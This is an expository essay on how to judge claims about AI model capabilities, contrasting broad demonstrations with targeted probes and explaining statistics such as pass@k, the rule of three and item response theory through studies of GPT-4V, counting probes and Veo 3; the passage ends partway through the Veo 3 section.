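# Judging claims about what AI models can do: broad demonstrations, targeted probes and the search for a model's limits

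## What a demonstration shows and what it leaves unknown

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. AI companies run these tests on their own models, and universities, government institutes and independent groups run others. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) note in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that decisions about funding, regulation and safety spending increasingly rest on the results.

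A capability here is what a system can do under stated conditions. This may differ a good deal from what it usually does. The conditions include the prompt (the wording of the request), the harness (the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test) and the budget (the money, time, attempts or tokens the system may use on a task). Tokens are the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. A trial is one attempt at a task, and reliability is the share of trials on a stated kind of task that succeed. A model that solves a certain kind of problem one time in fifty has the capability but very poor reliability, and someone who hears only that "the model can solve these problems" will probably imagine a more reliable model.

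Trials cost money, so evaluators have to decide how to spread them across tasks. In a demonstration, they show a model attempting many varied tasks, each once or a few times, and they usually pick the tasks and judge the answers themselves. In a targeted probe, they test one task repeatedly while changing its difficulty, wording or conditions to find where the model starts to fail. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that gives an aggregate score, such as the percentage of correct answers.

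| Form | Different tasks | Trials per task | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-style evaluation | Many | One or a few | Selected outputs with commentary |
| Benchmark | Many | One or a few | One aggregate score |
| Targeted probe | One, or very few | Many, under controlled changes | A success rate at each setting |

On these two scales a benchmark and a demonstration can occupy the same spot. The difference lies in when people make their choices. The designers of a benchmark fix the tasks and the scoring before the model runs, so its failures enter the score along with its successes. The author of a demonstration can look at the outputs first and then decide which ones to print. (Researchers also run open-world evaluations, in which a model gets one long real-world job, once or a few times, and they study the logs.)

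### The GPT-4V samples

*The Dawn of LMMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) is a clear example of a demonstration. It explores an early version of GPT-4V, the OpenAI model that added image input to GPT-4. An LMM, or large multimodal model, is a language model that also takes in other kinds of data, such as pictures. The paper's 124 figures are filled with sample exchanges in which GPT-4V adds up the tax on three receipts, names dishes, comments on X-rays, explains memes and browses the web for a mapo tofu recipe. Yang, Li and colleagues, all at Microsoft, acknowledged that they reported almost no measured scores and called the design less rigorous than benchmarking.

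The authors had decent reasons for working this way. GPT-4V wrote richer image captions than the reference answers in existing datasets, so a score against those references would have meant little. OpenAI had disclosed little about the training data, so outsiders could not tell whether the model had already seen the public test questions. Building new benchmarks would have taken far more work. The authors also wanted to record abilities that other people might miss "after a few unsuccessful trials", an aim that naturally leads to looking for successes. To guard against memorisation, they wrote their own questions, tried to use pictures that were absent from the internet or newer than April 2023, and mostly left worked examples out of the prompt, because such examples can give away the answer.

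A test with a photograph of 11 apples illustrates the method. The researchers asked GPT-4V to count the apples, and it answered 12. They added "Let's think step-by-step" and got 12 again. When they asked for a count row by row, the total came to 11, but only because errors in two of the rows canceled out. When they had the model work out the number of rows before counting, it answered 15. Finally, they told GPT-4V that it was an expert in counting and that they wanted to be sure of the right answer, and it got every row and the total correct. They then used this style of prompt in other parts of the study.

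The sequence shows that GPT-4V could count those apples. It is much weaker evidence that the expert prompt made the difference, because it includes only one answer per prompt. If the model's answers vary between attempts, five attempts with the plain prompt might also have produced a correct one.

A reader also cannot learn from these samples how often GPT-4V counts correctly. Yang and colleagues do print errors, marked in red, and in a further set of six counting pictures they point to one where the model found 12 people instead of 11. But they report no success rates and do not say how many attempts they left out or how those went. They note that hidden objects and cluttered scenes cause mistakes, but do not measure how much clutter it takes. In their introduction, they rightly warn that the abilities on display "may not consistently work across different samples", but they also credit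 GPT-4V with "impressive human-level capabilities" in many domains. Hand-picked samples cannot support that claim, because human level depends on how well a system does across cases in general.

Controlled tests of later models measured the weakness that the counting pictures had suggested. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two Claude models averaged 58% on seven very simple visual tasks, but scored close to 100% when the shapes were well apart.

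### Why a success weighs more than a failure

If a model fails at a task on Monday and succeeds on Tuesday, the success shows that it can do the task at least once under Tuesday's conditions. Monday's failure tells us very little about what the model cannot do, because a different prompt, a better tool or another attempt might have worked.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's ability but not upper bounds. An upper bound would require complete elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, training or more attempts, and nobody has a principled way to tell when that work is complete. Their concern is with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. These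 arguments often assume that a model cannot do harm with a dangerous ability it did not show in testing.

In a computer security benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes more data than its reserved memory can hold. Project Naptime later put the same model into a new harness, where it exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and 100% when it had several. The 5% was presumably a fair measurement of the model in its original setting, but it underestimated what GPT-4 Turbo could do in a single attempt by a factor of about 14.

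To treat a success as a lower bound on an ability, one must be clear about which ability it demonstrates. Barnett and Thiergart grant that a score of 60% on a standard set of security questions predicts a similar score on other questions from that set, but they add that real tasks do not come from the set. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues cite earlier work on MMMU, a college-level benchmark of questions about images, which found that 42.9% of the questions could be answered without the image. A correct answer to one of those questions does not necessarily show that a model can interpret images. Kapoor and colleagues describe errors in both directions. A score can be too high because test questions leaked into the training data, or too low because an agent (a model that acts through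 tools over many steps) ran into a CAPTCHA or a limit on requests during a task it could otherwise have done.

Barnett and Thiergart go further on failures than the logic requires. A failed search never proves that a model lacks a capability, but a long and varied search that keeps failing should still make the capability seem less likely. Their own discussion of misuse allows for this. If the worry is that some attacker will use the model, evaluators need only be better at elicitation than the attacker. They might have a version of the model without safety training, or be free to train it specifically for the dangerous task, and their failure would then be evidence about what a weaker team could achieve. The resulting bound applies only to a given amount of effort and access. Barnett and Thiergart accept in principle that evaluations could establish such a bound, but think that current ones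 fall well short of doing so.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) draws on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction, introduced in the 1960s, between competence, which is a system's underlying knowledge, and performance, which is what the system does when prompted to use it. For example, a native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb.

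Firestone's best example of a misleading failure is that infants drop their toys, as though they knew nothing of gravity. Yet when researchers show them puppet scenes, they stare measurably longer at an object floating in the air than at one resting on a surface. Their poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. His contrasting example is Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee brought up among people and taught American Sign Language so that the shape of his vocal tract would not limit him. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Because the researchers had removed the obvious obstacle, his failure was much better evidence that he lacked the ability.

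Firestone applies the same reasoning to machines. Kim and colleagues had trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all of them stayed at or near chance. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network could not get significantly above chance after a million examples. Firestone checked for superficial reasons for the failure, such as image sharpness, the choice of permitted answers or a task tailored to people, and found none that applied. He still limited his conclusion to those networks and accepted that another test might reveal the ability. This seems better than dismissing every failure, because how much a failure counts depends on which other explanations the testers have ruled out.

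A model can also fail a test despite having the ability the test is meant to measure. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) contrasts a student who cheats and passes with one who knows the material but fails out of anxiety, and criticizes researchers studying language models for looking almost exclusively for the cheat. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example that resembles the anxious student. Some models have learned only to continue text and cannot answer in the format required by false-belief tests, which check whether a model understands that another person can be mistaken. Such a model may still assign a higher probability to the right continuation than to the wrong one.

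Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues examined the vision encoders of two small open models, the components that turn an image into numbers for the language model to use. A simple classifier using those numbers could solve two of the visual tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy. The encoders had therefore captured the necessary information, but the models failed to turn it into correct answers. Whether such models have the capability is open to argument. The result is encouraging for someone who wants to improve them, but it doesn't help someone who has to rely on their answers, and for that person they lack the capability until somebody changes the conditions.

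### Best case, average and worst case

Even on a fixed task under fixed conditions, a system's performance can be described in several ways. Best-case performance is what the system achieves when people give it ample resources and help it past incidental obstacles. Average performance is what to expect of a typical attempt, and worst-case performance is what happens on the least favourable inputs. Kapoor and colleagues point out that only estimating the average requires large samples. A single success can be enough to show that something is feasible, though it doesn't show whether the next attempt will work.

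An average score depends on the conditions of the test, for people as well as machines. *H-ARC* (2024) measured how well people solve the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a collection of grid puzzles. The paper warns that its average describes internet workers paid at a particular rate, and that other incentives or more time pressure might have changed it. It expects a more lasting answer to the separate question of whether any human can solve a given puzzle.

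The measure called pass@k connects average performance to best-case performance. It is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. If each trial succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, then one trial fails with probability 1 − p and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Hence

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that counts apples correctly 20% of the time has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five trials (pass@5 = 1 − 0.8^5) and an almost 99% chance in twenty. An author who tries twenty times will nearly always have a success to print, and readers can't tell from that example alone whether the model is right 20% of the time or every time.

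The formula holds only if p is the same on every trial, which is rarely true across a collection of tasks. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving any task in a set on each attempt, while another always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both score 50% on average, but with ten attempts per task the first would solve about 99.9% of the tasks at least once, while the second would stay at 50% however many attempts it had. Extra attempts are also useful only if someone can recognise the successful one. A program can do this when the output is code that must pass a set of tests. Yang and colleagues could do it with the apples because they knew there were 11, but a user who needs the model to do the counting has three different totals (11, 12 and 15) and no way to choose between them.

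Finding a system's worst case requires a different kind of search. Firestone describes adversarial examples, which are ordinary pictures that researchers have altered slightly to change a classifier's answer completely, for instance from "orange" to "power drill". Such inputs almost never turn up by chance, so a system can fail on them and still have an excellent average.

### Three things that people call a limit

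People who say that a test has found "the limit" of a model may have any of three things in mind.

One kind of limit is a difficulty threshold, the point at which success falls below a chosen rate. To find it, testers need a scale of difficulty and repeated trials along that scale. They also have to state the rate, because a model's success falls below 80% at a lower difficulty than it falls below 50%. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues laid the groundwork for such a measurement by drawing pairs of circles at 16 spacings, from clearly overlapping to half a diameter apart, and varying their size and orientation. A model's time horizon is also a difficulty threshold. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes at a stated success rate.

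Another limit is the best result that any method can draw from the model. The evidence for it is a record of elicitation attempts, covering which prompts and harnesses people tried, with what budget, and whether the results were still improving when they stopped. GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 100% shows how much later attempts can improve on the first. The best result so far is a lower bound on this limit. If results plateau after many varied attempts, it is more plausible that little improvement remains to be found, but the plateau does not prove it.

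A limit can also be a region of failure, a class of inputs that the system gets wrong even though they look no harder than others it handles. Testers find these regions by changing one feature at a time and keeping the rest the same. The models that Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested could read a long word and identify a red circle without error. When the researchers drew the circle around one letter of a word and asked which letter it was, the models were wrong in 12% to 28% of cases. A demonstration that showed the word and the circle in separate figures would have produced two successes and missed this failure.

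## Why sampling many tasks measures an average and not a limit

Suppose an evaluator can run 600 trials. She could give a model 60 tasks ten times each, or 6 tasks a hundred times each. Using 60 tasks gives her a better estimate of how the model does across a whole class of tasks, but with only ten trials per task she learns much less about how it does on any one of them.

If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, and the trials are independent, the share of successes in n trials falls within the following margin of p about 95% of the time:

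1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At a true rate of 50%, this 95% interval is about ±31 percentage points with ten trials and about ±10 with a hundred. If the model's true rate were 50% on all 60 tasks, with ten trials each, it would still succeed at least eight times or at most twice on about six or seven of them by chance. A reader might mistake those tasks for the model's strengths and weaknesses.

For estimating the average over a whole class of tasks, though, 60 tasks are better than 6. Suppose the evaluator draws the tasks at random from a large class, and the model's success rates across that class average 50% with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The uncertainty in the estimated average then comes partly from chance within each task and partly from which tasks the evaluator drew, and only drawing more tasks can reduce the second part.

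| Plan | 95% margin on one task at a 50% rate | 95% margin on the average for the class |
|---|---|---|
| 600 tasks, 1 trial each | No useful estimate | about ±4 points |
| 60 tasks, 10 trials each | about ±31 points | about ±8 points |
| 6 tasks, 100 trials each | about ±10 points | about ±24 points |

Benchmark designers have good reason to ask many questions once each, but even a perfectly measured average doesn't locate a model's limit, because models with the same score can fail on quite different tasks. The average also depends on the mix of tasks. If a designer adds 60 easy tasks to 60 on which the model averages 50%, the score rises to nearly 75%, even though the model still starts to fail at the same difficulty.

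### When the model never fails

The formula above doesn't work when every trial succeeds, because an observed rate of 100% gives a margin of zero. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for f gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true failure rate were higher than that, n successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

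After 100 successes in 100 trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After ten successes in ten trials, it could be as high as 26%. Showing at the same confidence level that a system fails less than once in a thousand attempts takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

Suppose the model succeeds on all 600 trials in the 60-task plan. Its average failure rate across those tasks is then probably below 0.5%. But it could still fail a quarter of the time on one of the tasks, because that task had only ten trials.

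### Where a trial yields the most information

To locate a difficulty threshold, an evaluator needs some idea of how success falls as tasks get harder. The usual choice is a logistic curve from item response theory, the part of psychometrics that explains test results by the ability of the person tested and the properties of each question, or item:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance of success, θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale as ability. The number a, called discrimination, determines how steeply the chance of success falls as difficulty passes ability. When b equals θ, P is 50%, so estimating a model's θ means finding the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. METR, a group that tests AI systems, gets its time horizons from fitted curves of this kind.

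Statisticians measure how much a trial helps to pin down θ by its Fisher information. This is the square of the slope of the curve, divided by the variance of a single result. The slope is aP(1 − P) and the variance is P(1 − P), so the information from one trial is

a²P(1 − P)

The information a task provides is largest at P = 50%, where it equals a²/4. For a task that the model passes 98% of the time, it is 0.0196a², about one-thirteenth as much. The evaluator could have guessed that outcome beforehand, so she learns little from seeing it. Tasks that the model almost always fails are just as uninformative.

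Six hundred trials on tasks with a 98% success rate would therefore locate the threshold about as well as 47 trials at the threshold. A fairer comparison is a broad test that covers the difficulty scale evenly. If its success rates run from 99.75% down to 0.25%, the average information per trial is a third of the maximum, and a wider range would lower it further. Demonstrations tend to use easy tasks because people like to show what works.

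An evaluator who wants the 80% threshold must also estimate the steepness of the logistic curve, a, because that threshold lies 1.39/a below the 50% threshold. This takes trials at several difficulties on both sides of the 50% point. They should still be fairly close to that point, because far from it steep curves look much alike.

### Staircases and adaptive tests

This advice is hard to follow because nobody knows where the threshold is before testing. A staircase procedure, long used in hearing tests, finds it during testing. The tester makes the task one step harder after each success and one step easier after each failure. Because the model mostly succeeds below the threshold and mostly fails above it, the difficulty keeps moving back toward the threshold. The trials cluster around the difficulty at which the model succeeds 50% of the time, since a step up is then as likely as a step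 down.

If the tester instead makes the task harder only after two successes in a row, and still makes it easier after any failure, the two adjustments balance where P² = 50%, so the target success rate P becomes about 71%.

A staircase needs a difficulty setting that the tester can adjust, such as the number of digits in a sum. An existing benchmark has no such setting, but testers can estimate the difficulty of each question from the results of earlier models. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) fitted logistic curves to the results of 102 language models on six public benchmarks to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination. Their procedure then estimates a new model's ability after each answer and selects the unused question that is most informative at that estimate. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026)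 applies the same selection rule to safety tests.

Hofmann's team tried the method on saved training stages of six open models, checking how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same ability. With ten questions, the prediction was off by 20.0 places on average when the questions were random and scored by percentage correct, and by 10.1 when they were chosen adaptively and scored with an ability estimate. With 500 questions, the errors were much closer, at 9.1 and 8.3 places, because adaptive testing helps most when there are few questions. Much of the improvement came from the ability estimate, which cut the error to 14.1 places even with ten random questions. Choosing questions adaptively mainly reduced noise, so scores varied much less from one training stage to the next.

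The number of questions needed also changed during training. Hofmann and colleagues stopped each test once the estimate was precise enough to separate neighbouring models. In one training run, this took about 20 questions early on and more than 80 midway through. Any fixed number would have been too many early on or too few midway through.

This method is weak at the top of the scale. Questions that none of the 102 models answered correctly all received effectively the same maximum difficulty, so the fitted curves could not separate the moderately hard ones from the nearly impossible ones. A stronger model would quickly reach these questions. An adaptive test can find a new model's threshold only if someone has already measured how hard the tasks near that threshold are.

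### When tasks have no single order of difficulty

Staircases and adaptive tests both assume that tasks have a single order from easy to hard. The logistic curve includes this assumption by giving a model with higher ability a higher chance of success on every item.

In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption using the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. OpenBuddy and Smaug, two models built on Llama 3, scored 64.97% and 64.85%, a difference of seven questions. But OpenBuddy was better at putting adjectives in the right order and Smaug was better at logical deduction about three objects, so no single ranking of the two models can reproduce both results.

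The order may not hold even within one task. On a task about humorous misspellings of names, two versions of Mistral 7B differed by only four correct answers out of 250. But one did better by about 30 points when the correct option was A, and the other by about 35 points when it was C. Luo and colleagues therefore place every model and question on a map and add a term to the logistic curve that lowers the predicted chance of success as the distance between them grows. This allows two equally able models to do well on different questions.

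*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that one general ability factor may outweigh the others in language models, because they all learn by predicting internet text. That factor may well be adequate for ranking models that are far apart. Hofmann and colleagues had better results with a separate curve for each benchmark than with one curve for all six, though their attempts to model several abilities at once also did worse than the separate curves. Neither finding justifies relying on a single ordering to find where a particular model fails, and the reversals that Luo and colleagues found matter for that purpose.

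When a task can get harder in two ways, its threshold is a set of combinations rather than a single number. Suppose difficulty grows with the length x of the input and the amount y of irrelevant material in it. If both reduce success along a logistic curve, the model succeeds half the time at every combination on a line, a₁x + a₂y = c. A staircase that lengthens inputs with no irrelevant material finds the point where this line meets the x-axis. That point is a real threshold, but the model may fail on much shorter inputs that contain irrelevant material. To trace the line, the tester has to run a staircase at several values of y.

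A broad test also hides this structure by mixing questions that draw on different skills. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) gives the example of a "cardiology" score that combines recall of anatomy, reading of heart traces and knowledge of drugs, and argues that nobody could interpret it. Before fitting any curves, it used factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose scores rise and fall together, to check whether each medical topic had one underlying skill. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) similarly notes that a question about harmful behaviour may also reward truthfulness, so an ability estimated from such questions would blend the two.

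### What a finite test can guarantee

Assuming a logistic curve lets results on some tasks count as evidence about others. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask what is still possible without such assumptions.

Part of their paper concerns environments, meaning different sources of questions, such as the patients of different hospitals. If the environments are unrelated, an evaluator who wants to know the model's error rate in each of m environments to within ε needs on the order of m/ε² samples. The earlier interval formula makes this plausible. At a 50% rate the margin is roughly 1/√n, so a margin of ε takes about 1/ε² trials, or 100 trials for ±10 points. Sixty unrelated tasks at that precision would take about 6,000 trials, ten times the budget in the opening example.

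No choice of questions avoids this. Wu and colleagues prove it by supposing that a coin toss sets each environment's error rate slightly above or slightly below one half, so results in one environment give no information about another. However the evaluator divides n samples among m environments, at least one environment receives no more than n/m of them on average, and fewer than about 1/ε² samples are too few to tell whether its error rate is above or below one half.

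Estimating the error rate in only the worst environment is no easier than estimating it in every environment, because any of the m environments could be the worst and the evaluator has to look at all of them. A broad demonstration with one or two trials per task therefore gives weak support to a claim about the worst case, even if its author reports every trial.

Overlap between environments lowers the cost. If two hospitals see many of the same kinds of patient, an answer about one such patient counts towards both estimates. The evaluator can draw questions from a common pool and weight each result by how much more often a given environment would have asked that question than the pool does. Wu and colleagues show that a number of samples on the order of

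(1 + V) × log(m/δ)/ε²

is then enough, where δ is the chance of error that the evaluator accepts. V measures how badly the best possible pool fits the environment it fits worst. For each environment, it compares the probability p of a question with its probability q in the pool and averages (p/q − 1)² over the pool.

If 60 environments each draw evenly from their own half of a shared pool, for example, p/q is 2 for the questions an environment uses and 0 for the rest, so (p/q − 1)² is always 1 and V is at most 1. The factor in front of the logarithm is then 2. Testing each environment separately would make that factor 60, so using the shared pool lowers the bound on the number of samples by a factor of 30. The dependence on log m remains, and Wu and colleagues prove that some families of overlapping environments require it.

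Wu and colleagues' result about rules is more discouraging. People who say that a model "can add" usually mean that it adds any numbers correctly. The result concerns an evaluator with black-box access, who can put any question to the model but cannot look inside it, and who wants to estimate how many of all possible inputs the model gets wrong.

A task with 20-bit inputs has 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible inputs. Suppose one model is right on all of them, and another is wrong only on a block of 1,001 consecutive inputs, placed at random and unknown to the evaluator. If she tests 261 inputs, there is a more than 75% chance that she misses the block and sees the faulty model answer everything correctly, just as the perfect model does. Any estimate she then makes of the total number of failures across all inputs will be off by more than 500 for at least one of the models, because the true totals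 are 0 and 1,001.

In this small example she could do better by asking more questions, because 1,047 evenly spaced questions would include at least one from any block of 1,001 consecutive inputs. But every extra bit doubles the number of possible inputs, and real prompts are much longer than 20 bits. At 60 bits, the length of seven or eight characters of plain text, the same theorem implies that no evaluator can succeed with fewer than about 288 trillion questions. Assuming that the model is simple doesn't help either, because to fail on exactly one block it only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers, and a small circuit of logic gates can do this.

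Wu and colleagues also give a case in which a few tests are enough. A parity function reports whether the number of ones in a fixed selection of the input bits is odd or even. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a wrong one can't be wrong only on a few rare inputs. If an evaluator knows that the model computes some parity function and wants to check that it is the right one, each random question has a 50% chance of exposing a wrong one, and the chance that ten such questions all miss it is less than one in a thousand.

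The theorem covers small logic circuits. Wu and colleagues expect something similar to hold for neural networks but do not prove it. The theorem implies only that correct answers alone cannot rule out hidden blocks of failures, not that real models contain them. A claim that a model always follows a rule therefore needs another reason to think that untested inputs resemble the tested ones. One such reason is the logistic curve's assumption that failures become steadily more common as difficulty rises, which is worth testing separately.

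### What broad testing is good for

The hidden block of 1,001 failures would hardly matter to someone who wanted the average error rate, because it affects less than 0.1% of the inputs. Broad testing measures averages well, and it does so under weak assumptions. Wu and colleagues note that a random sample from a fixed source of questions gives a valid estimate of any model's performance on that source. The evaluator doesn't need a theory of difficulty or any knowledge of how the model works, but she does need a random sample, which the hand-picked examples in a typical demonstration are not.

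Broad testing can also turn up abilities and failures that nobody thought to look for. Suppose a model does badly on 5% of the kinds of task in some field. An evaluator who draws 60 kinds at random has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (the rule of three again, with tasks in place of trials). With 6 kinds, the chance is about 26%. A staircase on one well-chosen task cannot find a weakness in a different one. The same arithmetic applies to unexpected abilities, so it makes sense to start with a wide range of tasks when a new kind of model appears, as Yang and colleagues did with GPT-4V.

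Luo and colleagues made an unplanned discovery when they mapped the questions in BIG-Bench Hard. On their map, 250 questions about navigation fell into two separate groups, one of 145 questions whose answer was always "No" and one of 105 whose answer was always "Yes". Some models evidently did better when one of these words was correct, which has little to do with navigation. For two models whose totals differed by only 14 questions out of 5,761, removing the estimated contribution of such answer tendencies moved their ranks hundreds of places in opposite directions.

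The broad data could not explain the pattern, because questions with different answers might also differ in content. So Luo and colleagues varied the scoring in a separate test of 18 open models on 2,399 questions from four benchmarks. Grouping by correct answer was stronger when the scoring compared the probabilities of option labels such as A and B than when it compared the full text of the options. Part of the apparent difference in ability therefore depended on the scoring method. Most of these models were older, and current systems may not share the weakness. Still, it made sense to use broad data to find the pattern and then a controlled change to narrow down its cause.

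### A test that drills into a subject

Two recent projects looked for thresholds directly. Sheppert (2026) built *DepthCharge*, an automated test that questions a model about a subject in increasing detail. When the model answers correctly, the software asks about concepts from its answer. A model that mentions influenza viruses, for example, might next be asked about the mutations that protect them against a particular drug. The questions start with common knowledge, drawn from Wikipedia summaries, and move through textbook and professional material to specialist and recent research. Each tier has three levels of depth.

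The software tests the model on 30 questions at each depth. It multiplies the share of correct answers at that depth by the shares at all earlier depths, and stops when the product falls below 20%. The score is the sum of these products. For example, accuracies of 80%, 50% and 50% give products of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and a score of 1.4.

Sheppert tested five unnamed commercial models on medicine, constitutional law, ancient Rome and quantum computing. Overall accuracy ranged only from 73% to 87%, while the depth score ranged from 3.45 to 7.55. All five models scored 92% to 100% on common knowledge, but 17% to 77% on professional material. For four of the models, the order by depth also differed from the order on broad benchmarks. Model B ranked second on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but fourth on depth. Model D ranked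 last of the four on both benchmarks and second on depth.

This is suggestive, though four models make a very small sample. Models D, C and B had average depth scores of 5.81, 5.31 and 5.00 across the subjects. Sheppert estimates a standard error of about 0.3 for a score in one subject. If that is typical, D's lead over B is probably real, while the order of B and C could easily be due to chance. The broad benchmarks did not all agree either, since D came second on HumanEval, a programming test.

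The depth score depends partly on the settings. When Sheppert used one level per tier instead of three, the same model's score in medicine fell from 7.55 to 2.51, and with five levels it rose to 12.18. A score of 7 therefore has no meaning outside a particular set-up. Different models also receive different questions, because each model's answers affect what it is asked next. Another language model marks the answers, and when three such markers were compared on a sample of 100 answers, all three agreed on only 77.

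Thirty questions per depth are better than one, but the uncertainty is still considerable. At 50% accuracy, the 95% interval is about ±17 points (the paper also gives ±12 in places, which doesn't match its table). Even 30 correct answers out of 30 are consistent with a true accuracy as low as 88%. The rule of three gives a slightly higher lower bound, 90%, than Sheppert's interval.

### A limit located on one task

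The other project chose a task with almost no content. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) asked 205 models to count the identical items in a string, such as the letter a repeated with commas between. It tested each length once, in ascending order, and accepted only the exact number. The models had no tools, so they could not write a program to count the items.

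Dai and Fan define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. They estimate it by finding the length that best divides the results into a stretch of mostly right answers and a stretch of mostly wrong ones. Stopping at the first wrong answer would nearly always have placed the limit too low, because in 284 of 296 measurements that answer was an isolated slip with more correct answers after it.

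Wherever the test could find a boundary, the model eventually lost count. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627, although the test allowed for up to 3,000. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range about a tenth of the capacity, or about five items for a model with a capacity of 50. If a logistic curve described that drop, a trial with 40 items would yield less than a sixtieth as much information about the boundary as a trial with 50. A demonstration with 10, 20 and 30 items would most likely show such a model counting perfectly every time, with no sign that it would start failing near 50.

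The result is a difficulty threshold that is quite sensitive to the stated test conditions. One leading model counted letters up to 89 when commas separated them, but only up to 19 when a section sign (§) did. Across 16 models and 11 ways of writing the items, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation on a logarithmic scale. But among six open models with similar capacities, that share was only 39%, not much more than the 30% due to how the items were written. So the probe can separate models that count well from those that count poorly, but it is much less useful for ranking models that are close together.

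Each scan tries each length only once, so two scans of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, reached 89 in one scan and 64 in another. Dai and Fan decline to interpret differences of that size between two models.

In 77 models that could run with or without extended reasoning, turning it on changed the capacity by a median of zero and used a median of 224 times as many tokens, though individual models gained or lost a great deal of capacity. The test also excluded tools, so it doesn't set an upper bound on what these models could do with other methods. A model that can run code could count the items with a very short program.

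Dai and Fan chose counting because they suspect that, like long jobs, it requires keeping track of a quantity that changes at every step and is not written in the text. The evidence is still thin. Across 24 models, counting capacity correlated with METR's time horizon even after Dai and Fan controlled for general capability (partial correlation 0.74). They found this relation by screening 66 benchmarks, though it remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Adding counting capacity to a general index improved predictions of the time horizon by an estimated 0.06 in explained variance (95% interval −0.24 to 0.30), so it may not help at all.

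## Veo 3 and the claim that video models can reason

Research on whether video models can reason started with a very broad demonstration and later narrowed to single tasks. Dai and Fan could find a limit because they kept to one task and made it harder step by step.

In September 2025, a Google DeepMind team reported in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) that Veo 3, a model built to generate short videos, could also do dozens of tasks that normally require specialised vision software. The team gave Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction, and the model generated an eight-second video starting from the picture. For a maze, they supplied a drawing and asked for a mouse to walk to the cheese without crossing a black line. "Zero-shot" means that the model gets instructions but no training on the task. The team compares the video's frames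 to the reasoning steps that a language model writes out, and calls the process "chain-of-frames" reasoning.

The study used 18,384 videos. Only 744 came from its broad part, in which Veo 3 attempted 62 tasks 12 times each and the team judged whether each video solved its task. The rest came from seven tasks that the team measured on sets of images, with Veo 2 for comparison, and from a test of different prompts.

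### One success in twelve

Wiedemer and colleagues interpret the 62 tasks by a simple rule. A success rate above 0 suggests that the model has the ability, and a rate closer to 1 indicates that it solves the task reliably, whatever the random seed (the number that sets the noise from which a video starts). The interval methods of the previous section show how much twelve attempts can support:

| Successes in 12 attempts | Plausible success rates (95% confidence) | Tasks with this result |
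|---|---|---|
| 0 | below about 22% | None of the 62 |
| 1 | about 0.2% to 38% | Colouring a grey photograph, popping numbered bubbles in order, and three others |
| 12 | above about 78% | Deblurring a picture, opening a jar with robot hands, and 11 others |

Twelve successes in twelve attempts show that Veo 3 usually solves the task, though it might still fail one time in five. This applies only to the picture and prompt the team used, since only the seed changes between attempts. One success shows that the result is possible but is almost no evidence of how often it happens. If a task had produced no successes, the team could have ruled out a reliable ability under those conditions, but not a success rate of 10% or even 20%.

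One genuine success does show that the model can do a task, but the rule is an unreliable way to sort tasks. If Veo 3's true success rate on a task were 5%, it would have a 54% chance of failing all twelve attempts, so whether it appeared to have the ability would depend largely on luck. Three of the five tasks with a single success are among the 15 that the paper classes as reasoning.

Veo 3 scored above zero on all 62 tasks. An appendix describes 19 more tasks as failures, without giving success rates. These include tying a knot, finding a word in a grid of letters, folding a T-shirt and moving a sofa through a doorway. If the tasks were sorted by outcome, all 62 would necessarily score above zero, and we could infer little from that number about what share of visual tasks Veo 3 can do.

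The success rate also depends on what the judges accept. One prompt asked Veo 3 to show a person retrieving a walnut from an aquarium. The person retrieved it with a tool in 11 of 12 videos, but something passed through the glass in all but one of them.

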